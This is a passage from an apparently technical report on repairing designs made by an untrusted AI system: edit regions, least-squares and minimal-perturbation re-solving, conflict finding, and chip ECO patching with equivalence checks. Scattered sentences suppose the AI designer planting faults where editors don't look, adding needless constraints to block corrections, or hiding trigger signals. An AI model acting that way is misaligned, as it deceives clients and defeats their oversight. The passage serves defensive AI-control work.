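The graph records which unknowns appear in each equation but not the numbers, so it can miss a conflict. If e3 were b + c = 33.4, the graph would look the same. But e2 and e3 would then repeat each other with a 1.6 mm board, leaving b and c free to vary, and contradict each other with a 2.0 mm board.

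A numerical test can find such cases. *A review on geometric constraint solving* (Zou, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes one that uses the Jacobian, a table of slopes that shows how strongly each unknown affects each equation. If there are as many equations as unknowns, and no row of the table is a combination of the others at the solution, the system is well-constrained. But a program that hasn't found a solution yet has to run the test on some other shape, and a randomly chosen one can give a misleading result, for example if the corners of a triangle happen to lie on one line. One remedy is to use a "witness", an easily computed shape that has the same special relations as the solution, such as points that lie on particular lines.

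It is often simpler for a trusted editor to run the test on the untrusted design before changing anything. This works if the design satisfies its own equations, because it is then already a solution.

### How margin shrinks the region

Equations e2 and e3 set exact values, but many requirements allow a range. Suppose the gap under the lid only has to average at least 0.28 mm. With the tolerances in the earlier example, the heat sink would then touch the lid in about one unit in 740. Suppose also that the airflow is acceptable if the heat sink is 13 to 14 mm taller than the standoffs.

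| Edit | Dimensions that the equations reopen | Dimensions that need to change |
|---|---|---|
| Clip rule from 3 to 4 mm | d | d |
| Board from 1.6 to 1.8 mm | a, b, c, d | a |
| Board from 1.6 to 2.0 mm | a, b, c, d | a, b |

A 1.8 mm board leaves a gap of 0.3 mm, so the editor can leave everything else alone. A 2.0 mm board leaves only 0.1 mm, but shortening the standoffs by 0.18 mm widens the gap to 0.28 mm. The heat sink is then 13.58 mm taller than the standoffs, which is within the permitted range, so the heat sink and its clip can stay the same. An editor who used only the equations would have reconsidered twice as many dimensions.

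But the repair has used up all the gap's margin. A transistor 0.05 mm taller would have fit easily in the earlier design, but if someone chooses one later, another dimension will have to change.

In their review of the field, *Concepts of change propagation analysis in engineering design*, Brahma and Wynn (2023) observe that dependencies tend to multiply as engineers add detail to a design. A trusted editor who receives a finished design therefore has more dependencies to check than one who receives an earlier version.

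Margin matters even more for heat. Every component warms every other to some extent, so an edit region based on a graph of the thermal equations would include the whole board. But if the slower transistor setting warms the memory chip by 3 °C and the chip has 10 °C to spare, the editor does not need to change the chip. The processor has too little margin for the extra heat, so the region must include something the editor can change to keep it cooler. This could be the transistor setting itself, if a smaller slowdown would still reduce the noise enough.

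### Choosing an edit region

The equation graph contains only relationships that someone has written down. If the file has no thermal formulas, the transistor's switching setting may not share an equation with any other part, and the computed region would include only that setting. As with the stored design rules, the editor can't assume that the untrusted designer's equations are complete, and has to add the missing ones.

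Prediction can help show how far an edit reaches, since an experienced engineer may know that a power transistor tends to heat its neighbours even if the file doesn't mention it. But a low likelihood doesn't prove that a part is safe to ignore. If 20 parts each have an independent 5 percent chance of needing a change, there is about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will need it. Past records also come mostly from designers who were trying to make the product work, whereas an AI system that knew where editors expected trouble could plant a fault somewhere else.

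It makes sense to use prediction to decide which physical effects to include, then use equations and margins to decide what to reopen. A trusted editor could proceed as follows:

1. Open the suspect item and any value that must equal it, such as the board thickness in both files.
2. List every constraint that involves those values, adding physical effects that the file leaves out.
3. Calculate the margin that each constraint would have after the edit, and set aside those that still hold.
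4. For each broken constraint, open another value that could repair it, preferably one with plenty of margin and few other constraints.
5. Find new values for everything in the region, then repeat from step 2 until no constraint fails. Freeze the rest of the design.

Step 4 usually offers a choice. Brahma and Wynn note that designers can often make the same change in several ways, and that freezing a part forces the change to go elsewhere. For the 2.0 mm board, the editor needs to recover 0.18 mm. The transistor is a bought part, so its height is frozen. A shorter heat sink would cool less well, and the processor has little thermal margin. A taller housing might need a new mould. Shorter standoffs are the best choice if the solder joints under the board have enough clearance from the housing floor. If the client has already ordered the standoffs and won't change the heat sink or the housing,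 a 2.0 mm board can't meet the gap requirement. The client will then have to allow a change to one of these parts or accept a thinner board.

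## Re-solving with the fewest changes

After choosing an edit region, the trusted editor re-solves it by fixing the trusted new value, freeing everything in the region, and computing values that satisfy all the constraints. Often many sets of values satisfy them. The editor usually wants one close to the old design, because a more skilled designer chose the old values and the reviewer has already examined them. But staying close also preserves any fault that the reviewer missed.

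### The smallest correction

In the motor-drive unit, the 2.0 mm board leaves a gap of only 0.1 mm under the lid, and the editor wants the original 0.5 mm back. Suppose the housing, standoffs and heat sink may all change in height, by ΔH, Δb and Δc. A taller housing widens the gap, while taller standoffs or a taller heat sink narrow it, so

ΔH − Δb − Δc = 0.4.

With several constraints, the same statement becomes J Δx = r. Δx lists the changes, r lists how far each constrained quantity must move, and J is the Jacobian, the table of slopes. In this example, J = [1, −1, −1] and r = 0.4.

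One equation can't determine three unknowns. Stanford University's *Least-norm solutions of underdetermined equations* explains that m independent equations in n unknowns leave n − m free choices, which is two here. For instance, the editor could lengthen the standoffs and shorten the heat sink by the same amount without changing the gap.

The least-squares correction is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. To find it, introduce a multiplier λ for each equation and minimize

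½ ΔxᵀΔx − λᵀ(J Δx − r).

Setting the slope with respect to Δx to zero gives Δx = Jᵀλ. Substituting this into J Δx = r gives JJᵀλ = r, and therefore

Δx = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ r.

Any other solution adds some nonzero z with Jz = 0. Such a z is at right angles to Jᵀλ, so by Pythagoras's theorem it makes the total change larger. The formula works only if the equations are independent, because JJᵀ has no inverse when one row of J is a linear combination of the others.

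For the gap, JJᵀ = 3, so each dimension changes by 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133 mm. The housing gets taller and the other two get shorter.

This calculation leaves out the clip, which must stay 3 mm longer than the heat sink. Adding the clip's length as a fourth unknown and its rule as a second equation gives changes of 0.16 mm each for the housing and standoffs, and 0.08 mm each for the heat sink and clip. The heat sink changes less than before because changing it also means changing the clip.

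### Spreading the change or concentrating it

An editor who wants to change as few parts as possible could take the whole 0.4 mm off the heat sink. All the repairs in the table restore the 0.5 mm gap and satisfy the clip rule.

| Repair (all values in mm) | Housing | Standoffs | Heat sink | Clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 40.0 | 10.0 | 23.4 | 26.4 |
| Least squares, clip adjusted afterwards | 40.133 | 9.867 | 23.267 | 26.267 |
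| Least squares, clip rule included | 40.16 | 9.84 | 23.32 | 26.32 |
| Heat sink shortened | 40.0 | 10.0 | 23.0 | 26.0 |
| Standoffs shortened | 40.0 | 9.6 | 23.4 | 26.4 |

The kind of repair the editor gets depends partly on the software. *The Cassowary Constraint Solver* gives a small example in which x + y must equal 10, with equally strong preferences for x = 0 and y = 0. A least-squares solver returns 5 and 5. Cassowary, a solver for screen layouts that adds up errors without squaring them, returns 0 and 10 or 10 and 0. Every split between these has the same total error, but Cassowary's search moves between the corners of the set of solutions, so it stops at an extreme. An editor can use this by assigning each dimension a penalty per millimetre of change. The solver then makes the whole change in the dimension with the lowest penalty, unless a limit prevents it.

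A concentrated change is usually easier to review. Shortening the standoffs requires one new drawing and one set of checks, while either least-squares repair requires four of each. Small changes are harder to inspect. With a tolerance of ±0.10 mm, a heat sink that measures 23.33 mm satisfies both the old drawing and the 23.267 mm one, so an inspector can't tell which version it is.

Weighting the squares doesn't solve this. If the editor weights a change to the housing 100 times as heavily as the others and leaves out the clip, least squares still makes the housing 0.002 mm taller. To keep the housing as it was, the editor has to freeze it. SolveSpace, a free CAD program, uses least squares to solve sketches that aren't fully constrained, because this tends to give "less surprising" results as the user drags a point. Even so, values that the editor meant to keep can move if nothing fixes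 them.

Concentrating the change in one part means that part has to change more. The 23.0 mm heat sink is only 13.0 mm taller than the standoffs, the smallest difference the airflow range allows. Shortening the heat sink also means recalculating the thermal budget. Suppose the fins are 20 mm tall and account for 3 of the 4 K/W of thermal resistance between the transistor and its surroundings. Cutting 0.4 mm removes 2 percent of their height and raises R₁₁ to about 4.06 K/W, so the transistor warms from 97.5 to 98.1 °C. A little more heat also flows into the board. If R₁₂ rises from 1.5 to 1.52 K/W, the processor warms from 95 to 95.2 °C.

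The original design can tolerate both increases. But suppose an editor has already slowed the transistor's switching until it gives off 12 W, which puts the processor at its 98 °C limit. The same cut then raises the processor to 98.2 °C, and even the 0.08 mm cut would put it slightly over the limit. A solver given only the gap equation will still report success, so the editor must either add the thermal constraints or freeze the heat sink.

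### Limits and curved relationships

Most dimensions can change only within limits. If the solder joints under the board leave room to shorten the standoffs by only 0.1 mm, the first least-squares answer exceeds that limit. Cutting the standoffs' share from 0.133 to 0.1 mm and keeping the other two shares would recover only 0.367 mm. The editor has to fix the standoffs at their limit and solve again, which gives the housing and the heat sink 0.15 mm each. An active-set method automates this by treating a limit as an equation while it restricts the answer and releasing it when it no longer does. Borning, Marriott and colleagues use one in the least-squares solver they describe in *Solving Linear Arithmetic Constraints for User Interface Applications*.

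The gap requirement may also be a limit. If the average gap must be at least 0.28 mm, the solver has to recover 0.18 mm, so it moves each of the three free dimensions by 0.06 mm. It stops at exactly 0.28 mm because going further would mean a larger change. The smallest correction therefore tends to leave no margin on the constraint it repairs. An editor who wants margin has to specify a larger gap.

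The result also depends on whether the editor enters a condition as a requirement or a preference. Borning and Marriott's group gives preferences different strengths, and a stronger one completely overrides a weaker one. A typical preference is that things should stay where they were unless there is a reason to move them. When a preference conflicts with a requirement, the solver gets as close to the preference as it can and reports no error. This is convenient for someone dragging a picture to the edge of a window, but risky in a trusted edit. If the editor entered the 2.0 mm board as a preference and kept the other parts fixed, the solver would return a board of 1.82 mm, the thickest that leaves a 0.28 mm gap. The editor should enter the trusted value as a requirement and the old values in the edit region as preferences.

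When a relationship is curved, the editor has to repeat the calculation with new slopes. Suppose a trusted engineer lowers the bending limit to 0.40 mm for the 4 mm plate, which bends 0.50 mm under load. The slope at 4 mm is −0.375 mm of bending per millimetre of thickness, which gives a first estimate of 4.267 mm. By the cube law, a plate of that thickness would still bend 0.412 mm. Recalculating with the slope there gives 4.308 mm, and a third round gives 4.309 mm, which is correct to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre.

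This is Newton's method, and SolveSpace uses a modified version of it. With several free dimensions, each round applies the least-squares formula to the latest values. Sometimes the values never converge. When they do, the result satisfies the constraints and is usually near the old design, though it may not be the nearest possible one.

### When the choices are discrete

Many design choices come from a list, such as a catalogue of resistors or the layers on which a trace can run. Rounding a continuous answer to the nearest item can undo the repair. If standoffs come only in steps of 0.5 mm, 9.867 mm rounds to 10.0 mm, and the gap falls to 0.367 mm. If the solder joints had room for 9.5 mm standoffs, changing the standoffs alone would leave a 0.6 mm gap and keep the airflow within its range.

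Zivan, Grubshtein and Meisels (2011), in *Hybrid search for minimal perturbation in Dynamic CSPs*, study this kind of repair for timetables, where a new clash between two meetings shouldn't force everyone to learn a new schedule. Their "minimal perturbation problem" has three parts:

- a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, a list of possible values for each, and constraints on which values can go together
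- an old assignment of values to the variables
- a distance between assignments, here the number of variables whose values differ.

Re-solving means finding an assignment that satisfies every constraint and is as close as possible to the old one. The old assignment may violate some constraints, and often does after a trusted edit. To keep a trusted value unchanged, the editor adds a constraint that allows only that value.

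The search method alternates between two phases. The first considers only old values and looks for a large group that can be kept together. The second holds that group fixed and tries every permitted value for the remaining variables. Separating the phases saves work because each variable has only one old value, so the first phase has far fewer combinations to consider.

In their example, v₁, v₂ and v₃ can each be 1, 2 or 3. Originally all three had to differ, and the old solution was 1, 2, 3. The new constraints are v₂ < v₁, v₁ = v₃ and v₂ ≠ v₃.

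| Old values kept | What happens | Fewest changes found |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ = 1 | The old values of v₂ and v₃ both conflict with it. The second phase fails because v₂ has no value below 1. | None yet |
| v₂ = 2, v₃ = 3 | The second phase sets v₁ to 3, giving 3, 2, 3. | 1 |
| v₃ = 3 only | The search stops here, since this would mean at least two changes. | 1 |

The program can abandon more branches early by looking for pairs of old values that conflict. The new solution can keep at most one value from each pair, so if the pairs don't overlap, each one requires at least one change.

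Zivan and colleagues tested the method on 30 meetings with ten time slots each. As they added links between previously independent meetings, the minimum number of changes needed to reach a valid timetable rose from an average of 1 to 6.44. The search took about the same time throughout and was up to 10,000 times as fast as an earlier method. On some of their random problems, it found the closest solution with less work than a standard solver needed to find any solution.

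ECLiPSe, a ready-made constraint-programming system, also supports this kind of repair. It can keep an old solution as "tentative" values and check which of them break the new constraints. When a variable needs a new value, the program can choose one that conflicts with as few of the other tentative values as possible. The ECLiPSe documentation mentions users who reject a solution for reasons that aren't in the program, much as a reviewer might reject a trace just because it looks suspicious.

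### How hard the search can become

Finding the closest solution is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every such problem. Hebrard, O'Sullivan and Walsh show in *Distance Constraints in Constraint Satisfaction* that deciding whether there is a solution fewer than d changes away is NP-complete, like many well-known scheduling and routing problems. A program that could decide this would find the smallest distance in only a few runs, because each answer can halve the remaining range. For a product with 101 choices, seven runs would be enough.

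Re-solving is difficult partly because any valid solution may be hard to find, but Hebrard and colleagues note that finding one close to the original can be hard even when finding some solution is easy. Limiting the number of changes leaves fewer designs to search. A design with 100 choices and ten options for each has about 400,000 variants that differ from it in exactly two choices, about 118 million that differ in three, and about 4.4 trillion that differ in five. A program can easily check 400,000 designs against simple rules, but not if each check takes an hour of thermal simulation.

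These results describe the worst cases, and the timetable tests show that many practical problems are much easier. A greater difficulty for the editor is that a close solution may not exist.

### When no similar design exists

As constraints rule out more combinations, randomly generated problems go from having many solutions to having none. The hardest problems lie near this changeover, in the critical region. Wallace, Grimes and Freuder (2011), in *Dynamic Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found that after even a slight change, a problem in this region may have no solution similar to the old one.

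Their problems had 50 variables with ten possible values each, and 225 constraints. The researchers started with 25 problems and made three altered versions of each by removing five constraints and adding five others. They solved every original problem 100 times, trying the values in random order, and counted the fewest changes needed to turn each solution into one that solved an altered version. The average was 21.2 changes out of a possible 50. The old solution still worked unchanged in only 12 percent of runs. In one altered problem, the nearest solution was always at least 40 changes away.

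The minimum number of changes also depended on which solution of the original problem the researchers started from. In another altered problem, it ranged from 0 to 38. Two designs that meet the same requirements equally well can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to correct.

In a related paper, *Solving Dynamic Constraint Satisfaction Problems by Identifying Stable Features*, the same researchers tested a repair program that undoes old values only when they conflict with new ones. At first, the altered constraints forced it to discard only one to three values. But in many cases each replacement caused new conflicts, until the program had undone most of the old solution. Even the better version tried an average of about 235,000 partial solutions with one search rule and 6.6 million with another. Solving the altered problems from scratch took about 3,600 and 2,600, respectively.

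Repair was easier than average in about a quarter of the 75 altered problems, where the repair program needed fewer than ten steps and the nearest solution was at most seven changes away. A trusted editor could therefore try local repair first, with a strict time limit, and solve the region from scratch if the repair doesn't finish in time.

A solver that starts afresh can still use the old design. Wallace and colleagues found that the variables causing the most conflicts stayed largely the same after an alteration. They built a solver that starts with these variables and tries each one's old value first. It was faster than the same solver without the old values, and in most cases its solutions were about as close to the old ones as possible. In the motor-drive unit, such a solver might start with the parts that determine the lid gap and the processor's temperature.

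### From random problems to engineering designs

Two differences make random problems look worse than engineering designs. Random constraints join variables without any pattern, whereas engineers group parts into sub-assemblies that can contain a change. They also permit arbitrary pairs of values, so a constraint that forbids 5 may allow 4 and forbid 3. Physical relationships are usually smoother, so if a heat sink is slightly too tall, a slightly shorter one will probably fit. A small error in a continuous design has a small correction, as long as the slopes in J aren't too small and the correction doesn't hit a limit.

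The kind of alteration matters too. Wallace and colleagues replaced five constraints that each joined two variables, while a trusted editor may only set the value of one variable. Zivan and colleagues cite an earlier repair method that was practical only for alterations of the single-variable kind. Counting changed variables also gives a 0.01 mm shift the same weight as a 10 mm shift. A repair that moves 20 dimensions very slightly might work well, though someone would still have to review all 20.

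Real products can have a great many alternatives. *Finding Diverse and Similar Solutions in Constraint Programming*, by Hebrard, Hnich and colleagues, uses a model of the options for a Renault Mégane with 101 variables, 113 constraints and more than 1.4 trillion valid configurations. Wallace and colleagues counted between about 3,500 and 110,000 solutions in each of the 20 random problems for which they listed totals. But car options, unlike the dimensions of a motor drive, are planned so that customers can combine them.

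A heavily optimized design may be closer to the critical region, since it has little margin and therefore few nearby alternatives. The pessimistic results could be a better guide to it than the car example. This is a guess, because none of these studies measured how far apart the valid designs of a physical product are.

A client could ask for a repairable design from the start. *Robust Solutions for Constraint Satisfaction and Optimization*, by Hebrard, Hnich and Walsh, describes "super solutions", which guarantee that if a few variables lose their values, a few changes elsewhere can repair the solution. The client can restrict which variables may fail and which ones a repair may change. For the motor-drive unit, the client might ask that any one mechanical dimension be replaceable without changing the housing. A trusted program would have to check this guarantee, and meeting it would probably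 make the product larger or heavier.

### When no values satisfy every constraint

When a solver fails, the editor first has to find out whether a solution exists. A search that tries or rules out every combination can prove that none does. If a numerical solver doesn't converge, a solution may still exist, because the solver may have started from a poor initial guess. SolveSpace's manual says that failures usually come from inconsistent or redundant constraints, and redundant ones may still have a solution.

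If there really is no solution, the editor should look for a minimal conflict, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold but would have a solution if any one of them were removed. A simple way to find one is to remove the constraints one at a time, solve again after each removal, and put a constraint back only if removing it made a solution possible.

Suppose the client has frozen the standoffs, the heat sink, the transistor and the housing, and still requires a 2.0 mm board and an average gap of 0.28 mm. The unit must also satisfy the clip and airflow rules. Removing either rule still leaves no solution, so neither is part of the conflict. Removing any one of the other six constraints makes a solution possible, so all six are part of it. Relaxing the airflow rule would have weakened the design without resolving the conflict. A large design may contain several conflicts, so the editor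 has to repeat the test after resolving the first.

Before anyone gives up a requirement, the editor should trace each constraint in the conflict to a source the client trusts. An untrusted designer could block a correction by adding a constraint the product doesn't need. If a constraint appears only in the untrusted design, a trusted engineer should decide whether the product needs it.

The next option is to widen the edit region by freeing one of the frozen values in the conflict. Here the client might cancel the order for 10.0 mm standoffs. Freeing a part outside the conflict, such as the clip, would add work without making a solution possible.

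The remaining option is to relax a requirement, and that decision belongs to someone the client trusts to judge the consequences. The editor can help by calculating the smallest relaxation that would make a solution possible. Borning and Marriott's group uses a similar method to add a constraint to a solved system. Their program adds a variable for the amount by which the new constraint fails, then minimizes it. If the minimum isn't zero, the constraints have no solution.

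For the motor-drive unit, the smallest shortfall is 0.18 mm. The person responsible for the gap could accept an average of 0.10 mm, which would leave the heat sink touching the lid in 14 percent of units, or the reviewer could accept a 1.8 mm board. If nobody can relax any of the six constraints, no new values will make the edit work, and someone has to change the structure, perhaps by moving the transistor to the underside of the board and cooling it through the housing floor.

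## Partial regeneration inside frozen surroundings

Re-solving changes the values in the edit region but keeps its parts and connections. When no values work, the trusted editor can use partial regeneration, which redesigns the region with different parts or connections and leaves everything outside it unchanged. In the motor-drive unit, the editor might move the transistor to the underside of the 2.0 mm board and replace the finned heat sink with a metal block that carries heat into the housing floor.

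The standoffs leave 10.0 mm under the board. A 4.5 mm transistor and a 5.0 mm block leave 0.5 mm of that for a soft pad that conducts heat. If the block's height can vary by ±0.10 mm, as the heights of the standoffs and the transistor can, the pad must fill a gap of anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 mm. The board's thickness no longer affects this fit, because the underside of the board rests on the standoffs. That dependence came from the order in which the parts were stacked, so re-solving could not have removed it.

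The new structure still has to match the geometry of the frozen boundary, such as the positions of the screw holes and connectors, and it must also handle the heat that crosses that boundary. An editor who knew only the geometry could produce a unit that fits but overheats. The processor must stay at or below 98 °C in surroundings of 50 °C, and its own heat raises its temperature by 30 °C, so the regenerated region may add at most 18 °C. If the transistor gives off 13 W after the switching edit, R₁₂ can be no higher than 18/13 ≈ 1.38 K/W, compared with 1.5 in the old layout.

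Partial regeneration takes more skill than re-solving because the editor has to invent new structure. Chip engineers have the most developed methods for it. They often have to change a finished design late in a project, and they have software that can generate and check the new structure.

### How engineers change a finished chip

An engineering change order (ECO) is a small late change that leaves most of a chip's design untouched. A functional ECO changes what the circuit computes, while a timing ECO makes signals arrive on time without changing what they mean. ECOs have become much larger and more common. Li and Stratman (2025), in *The Future of Functional ECO Automation and Logical Equivalence Checking*, compare a typical project in 2010, with one or two ECOs of up to 20 gates each, with one in 2023, which might have more than 100 ECOs, some of over 1,000 gates. (A gate is a tiny circuit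 that combines a few 0s and 1s into one output.)

Jiang, Kravets and Lee, in *Engineering Change Order for Combinational and Sequential Design Rectification*, describe the usual procedure. With the final check added, it has seven steps:

1. An engineer revises the specification. Software converts it into a new netlist, with only light optimization, and compares this with the finished one.
2. The software chooses which signals in the finished netlist to replace.
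3. It derives a patch, a small circuit that produces the new signals from ones that already exist.
4. It finds places on the chip for the patch's gates.
5. It reroutes the wires around them.
6. It rechecks timing and supply voltage, and repairs any violations.
7. An equivalence checker tries to prove that the patched circuit computes the same function as the revised specification.

### A patch with one gate

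The 2017 ICCAD Contest, a competition for programs that generate patches, published an example small enough to check by hand. The finished circuit has three inputs, a, b and c, and two outputs, y1 and y2:

- g1 = a AND b
- g2 = a XOR c, which is 1 when a and c differ
- g3 = b NOR c, which is 1 when both are 0
- y1 = g1 AND g2
- y2 = t OR g3

The signal to replace is t. The revised specification requires

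y1 = a AND b AND (NOT c)
y2 = (a AND NOT c) OR (a NOR b) OR (b AND c).

The finished circuit already computes y1 correctly. The table shows what t must be for y2 to be correct too.

| a b c | Required y2 | g3 | Required t | g1 | g2 | g1 OR g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
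| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | Either | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In two rows g3 already makes y2 equal to 1, so t can take either value. In the other six, g1 OR g2 gives the required value, so the patch is a single OR gate.

A real block can have hundreds of inputs, so a program can't list every row. It uses a satisfiability solver instead, which either finds 0s and 1s that make a logical formula true or proves that there are none. In *A Robust Functional ECO Engine by SAT Proof Minimization and Interpolation Techniques*, Wu, Yang and colleagues describe a method that first picks some existing signals as inputs to the patch. The solver then searches for two rows in which those signals have the same values, but t = 0 would give a wrong output in one row and t = 1 would give a wrong output in the other. If the solver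 finds such a pair, no patch with those inputs can work, because a patch can't give different outputs for identical inputs.

The signal g1 alone fails because it is 0 in both 001 and 010, but t must be 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The signal g2 alone also fails because it is 0 in both 010 and 111, which require different values of t. With g1 and g2 together, the solver proves that no conflicting pair exists. A method called Craig interpolation can then extract a patch from the proof. The patch is a formula that uses only the chosen signals and is 1 wherever t must be 1 and 0 wherever t must be 0.

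Wu and colleagues' program first tries to fix common errors, such as a missing inverter, a wire from the wrong signal or a gate of the wrong type. It then uses interpolation for the errors that remain. Interpolation can always find a patch, since in the worst case the program can replace a faulty output completely, but such a patch is often very large.

### Why the smallest patch may be unusable

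Earlier researchers had mostly tried to minimize the number of gates in a patch. The ICCAD Contest organizers warned that the results might be unusable in industry because the researchers had ignored the physical chip. Even a one-gate patch is unusable if one of its inputs arrives too late or has to come from the other side of the chip.

The contest therefore gave each existing signal a weight that represented the physical difficulty of using it. In the example, a, b and c each weigh 5, and g1 and g2 each weigh 2. Patches are ranked by the total weight of their inputs, lowest first, and the number of gates only breaks ties.

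| Patch for t | Inputs | Cost | Gates | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a AND b) OR (a XOR c) | a, b, c | 15 | 3 | Yes |
| (a AND b) OR (NOT a AND c) | a, b, c | 15 | 4 | Yes |
| g1 OR g2 | g1, g2 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| g1 AND g2 | g1, g2 | 4 | 1 | No, wrong for three of the eight inputs |

Here the smallest correct patch also has the lowest score. But suppose the gate that produces g2 is far from y2, and engineers give g2 a weight of 20. The one-gate patch then scores 22. The three-gate patch is the better choice because it computes its own copy of g2 from a and c and scores 15.

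The choice of which signals to replace can matter more than the design of the patch. In one of Li and Stratman's examples, a poor choice adds a second subtractor and reconnects hundreds of wires, although reconnecting two wires would have been enough. *Efficient Rectification Signal Validation for Optimal Functional ECO Patch Generation* (Tung, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds all the workable sets of signals among a group of candidates, then ranks them. Combined with an open-source patch generator, the method produced patches that were on average 44 percent smaller than those of a leading commercial tool on benchmark circuits. This result measures only size, so it doesn't show how much easier the patches would be to place and route.

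Optimization can hide the best place to make a change. In *Learning to Automate the Design Updates From Observed Engineering Changes*, Kravets, Jiang and Riener describe revisions from real chip projects. One revision added a single term to an expression, changing "a and not b" to "a and not b and d". But the block containing the expression appeared 48 times, and each copy affected 40 outputs. After aggressive optimization, this change could require a patch with more than 100 inputs and outputs. In another case, the optimizer could absorb the signals that needed changing into the surrounding logic, making it hard to find anywhere to attach a patch. An untrusted AI system that optimized aggressively would cause the same difficulty even if it were honest. The client could ask it to keep certain signals intact, though this would probably make the design somewhat slower or larger.

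Removing a signal can be much easier than adding one. In another of Kravets and colleagues' cases, the revision dropped a signal from an expression, and the engineers only had to connect the affected gate inputs to a constant 1. A trusted editor who suspects a signal is a hidden trigger might be able to disable it this way. But other gates may use the same signal for legitimate purposes, so the editor must disconnect it only where it is suspect.

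### Fitting the patch onto the chip

The options depend on whether the manufacturer has already made the masks. Before then, software can move nearby cells slightly to make room for the patch. Afterwards, engineers try to use spare cells, which are unused gates that the designers scattered across the chip in advance. They then need new masks only for the metal wiring, and these cost less than a full set. However, spare cells take up area and leak power in every chip.

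The nearest spare cell may be of the wrong type. Software can rewrite the patch to use the available cells, for example by building an OR gate from a NOR gate and an inverter. It can also hold one input of a larger gate constant, so that a three-input OR gate with one input at 0 works as a two-input OR gate.

The software then checks timing. Suppose a signal has 1.00 nanosecond to reach its destination and previously took 0.95. If the patch adds 0.04 for the new gate and 0.03 for the wire, the signal arrives 0.02 nanoseconds late. A timing ECO might replace a gate on that path with a faster one, or shorten a wire by moving a cell. Either repair could delay another signal, so the software has to recheck every path the repair affects. It should also repeat the equivalence check if the repair changed any gates.

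Jiang and colleagues observe that engineers often do the logical and physical parts of an ECO separately. The software that designs the patch has the most freedom to change it, but the software that places the patch has more information about the available space and wiring. A trusted editor who revises a circuit diagram before seeing the board layout has a similar problem.

### What equivalence checkers still can't decide

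The simplest case is combinational logic, whose outputs depend only on its present inputs. The checker uses a satisfiability solver to search for an input that makes the two circuits' outputs differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. Testing could not establish this for a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers, because its 64 input bits allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs.

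Most chips also contain registers, which store values from one clock cycle to the next. If every register in one circuit corresponds to a register in the other, the checker can treat the logic between registers as combinational. But if an edit adds, removes or moves registers, the checker may have to analyze long sequences of stored values. According to Jiang and colleagues, patching such circuits automatically is much harder in practice, and few researchers have studied it.

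Even combinational multipliers are difficult to check. Li and Stratman note that a 32-bit multiplier adds 32 partial results, and designs can add them in different orders. There are 32! orders, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, and designs can also produce the partial results in different ways. Two correct multipliers may therefore share few internal signals for the checker to match.

They list several other problems that remain open. Some floating-point circuits round their answers differently but acceptably, so the checker needs to allow small differences. Circuits produced by high-level synthesis, which turns a program-like description into hardware, may give the right answer several clock cycles earlier or later than the reference. Checkers also need to confirm that a safety-critical circuit has kept its redundancy. Suppose three identical circuits vote on an answer, so that the answer is still right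 if one fails. If an edit merges them into one, the outputs stay the same as long as nothing breaks, and an ordinary equivalence checker reports no difference.

When a comparison is too hard, the checker may stop without a result or report a difference that isn't real. Li and Stratman say that some designers accept a chip that is slower, larger or uses more power so that the checker can finish. A client could impose the same condition on an untrusted AI system by rejecting any design that the checker couldn't compare with its specification.

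The value of the proof also depends on where the reference came from. If trusted engineers wrote the complete specification, the checker can reveal faults even in logic that nobody suspected. If the editor instead made the reference by changing one line of the untrusted design, any other fault would be present in both circuits, so the proof shows only that the patch made the requested change.

### Patching before the circuit exists

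High-level synthesis produces a circuit from a program-like description, and a small change to the description can cause large changes in the circuit. *Graph-Based ECO and Patch Generation for High-Level Synthesis* (Azadi, Rigge and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in XLS, Google's open-source synthesis software. XLS represents a design as a graph in which each node is an operation, such as an addition, and each edge carries a value from one operation to another.

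Their method looks for the fewest edits that turn the old graph into the revised one. Adding or deleting a node or edge counts as one edit, and the method never matches nodes or edges of different types. For example, to change (a + b) × c into a − (b × c), it can keep the multiplication but has to replace the addition with a subtraction and reconnect the edges. It then tries to keep each remaining operation in its original pipeline stage, the clock cycle in which it takes place. Later changes and equivalence checks are easier if the old and new registers still correspond.

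Azadi and colleagues tested the method on seven designs and report that it reused up to 95 percent of a design's structure and 92 percent of its schedule. The reuse percentages in the table are calculated with their formula from the edit counts they list, and the maximum is slightly lower.

| Design | Change | Structure reused | Equivalence check on the graph | Equivalence check on the final circuit |
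|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC32 | Different polynomial | 87% | Passed | Passed |
| ApFloat MAC | Wider exponent | 51% | Not supported | Passed |
| Simple RISC-V | Faster register reads | 51% | Passed | Passed |
| FIR Filter | Handling of multiplication by zero | 62% | Passed | Registers did not match |
| Histogram | Division-by-zero fix | 92% | Not supported | Did not finish |
| Vector Core | Overflow fix | 84% | Passed | Registers did not match |
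| ZSTD Frame Decoder | More pipeline stages | No patch needed | Passed | Passed |

For the ZSTD Frame Decoder, only the number of pipeline stages changed and the source description stayed the same, so the method skipped patching. In the new schedule, it kept 87 percent of the operations in their original stages.

The size of a change in the source did not reliably predict the size of the patch. The histogram circuit had the highest reuse of the patched designs, but it was also the only one for which neither equivalence check gave a result, so a design with high reuse still needs a proof. Reuse may also be a poor measure of how much hardware stays the same. Azadi and colleagues point out that multipliers can make up 5 percent of the nodes but 80 percent of the area, so replacing a few of them could mean rebuilding most of the chip.

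The method also slows down as designs grow. It generated patches for small designs in under a minute, but needed more than an hour and tens of gigabytes of memory for the largest, which had fewer than 1,000 nodes.

### Trying each edit on a copy

*PACT* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates timing ECOs on FPGAs, chips whose logic and wiring engineers can configure after manufacture. It starts with a design that is already placed and routed and tries to make it run faster.

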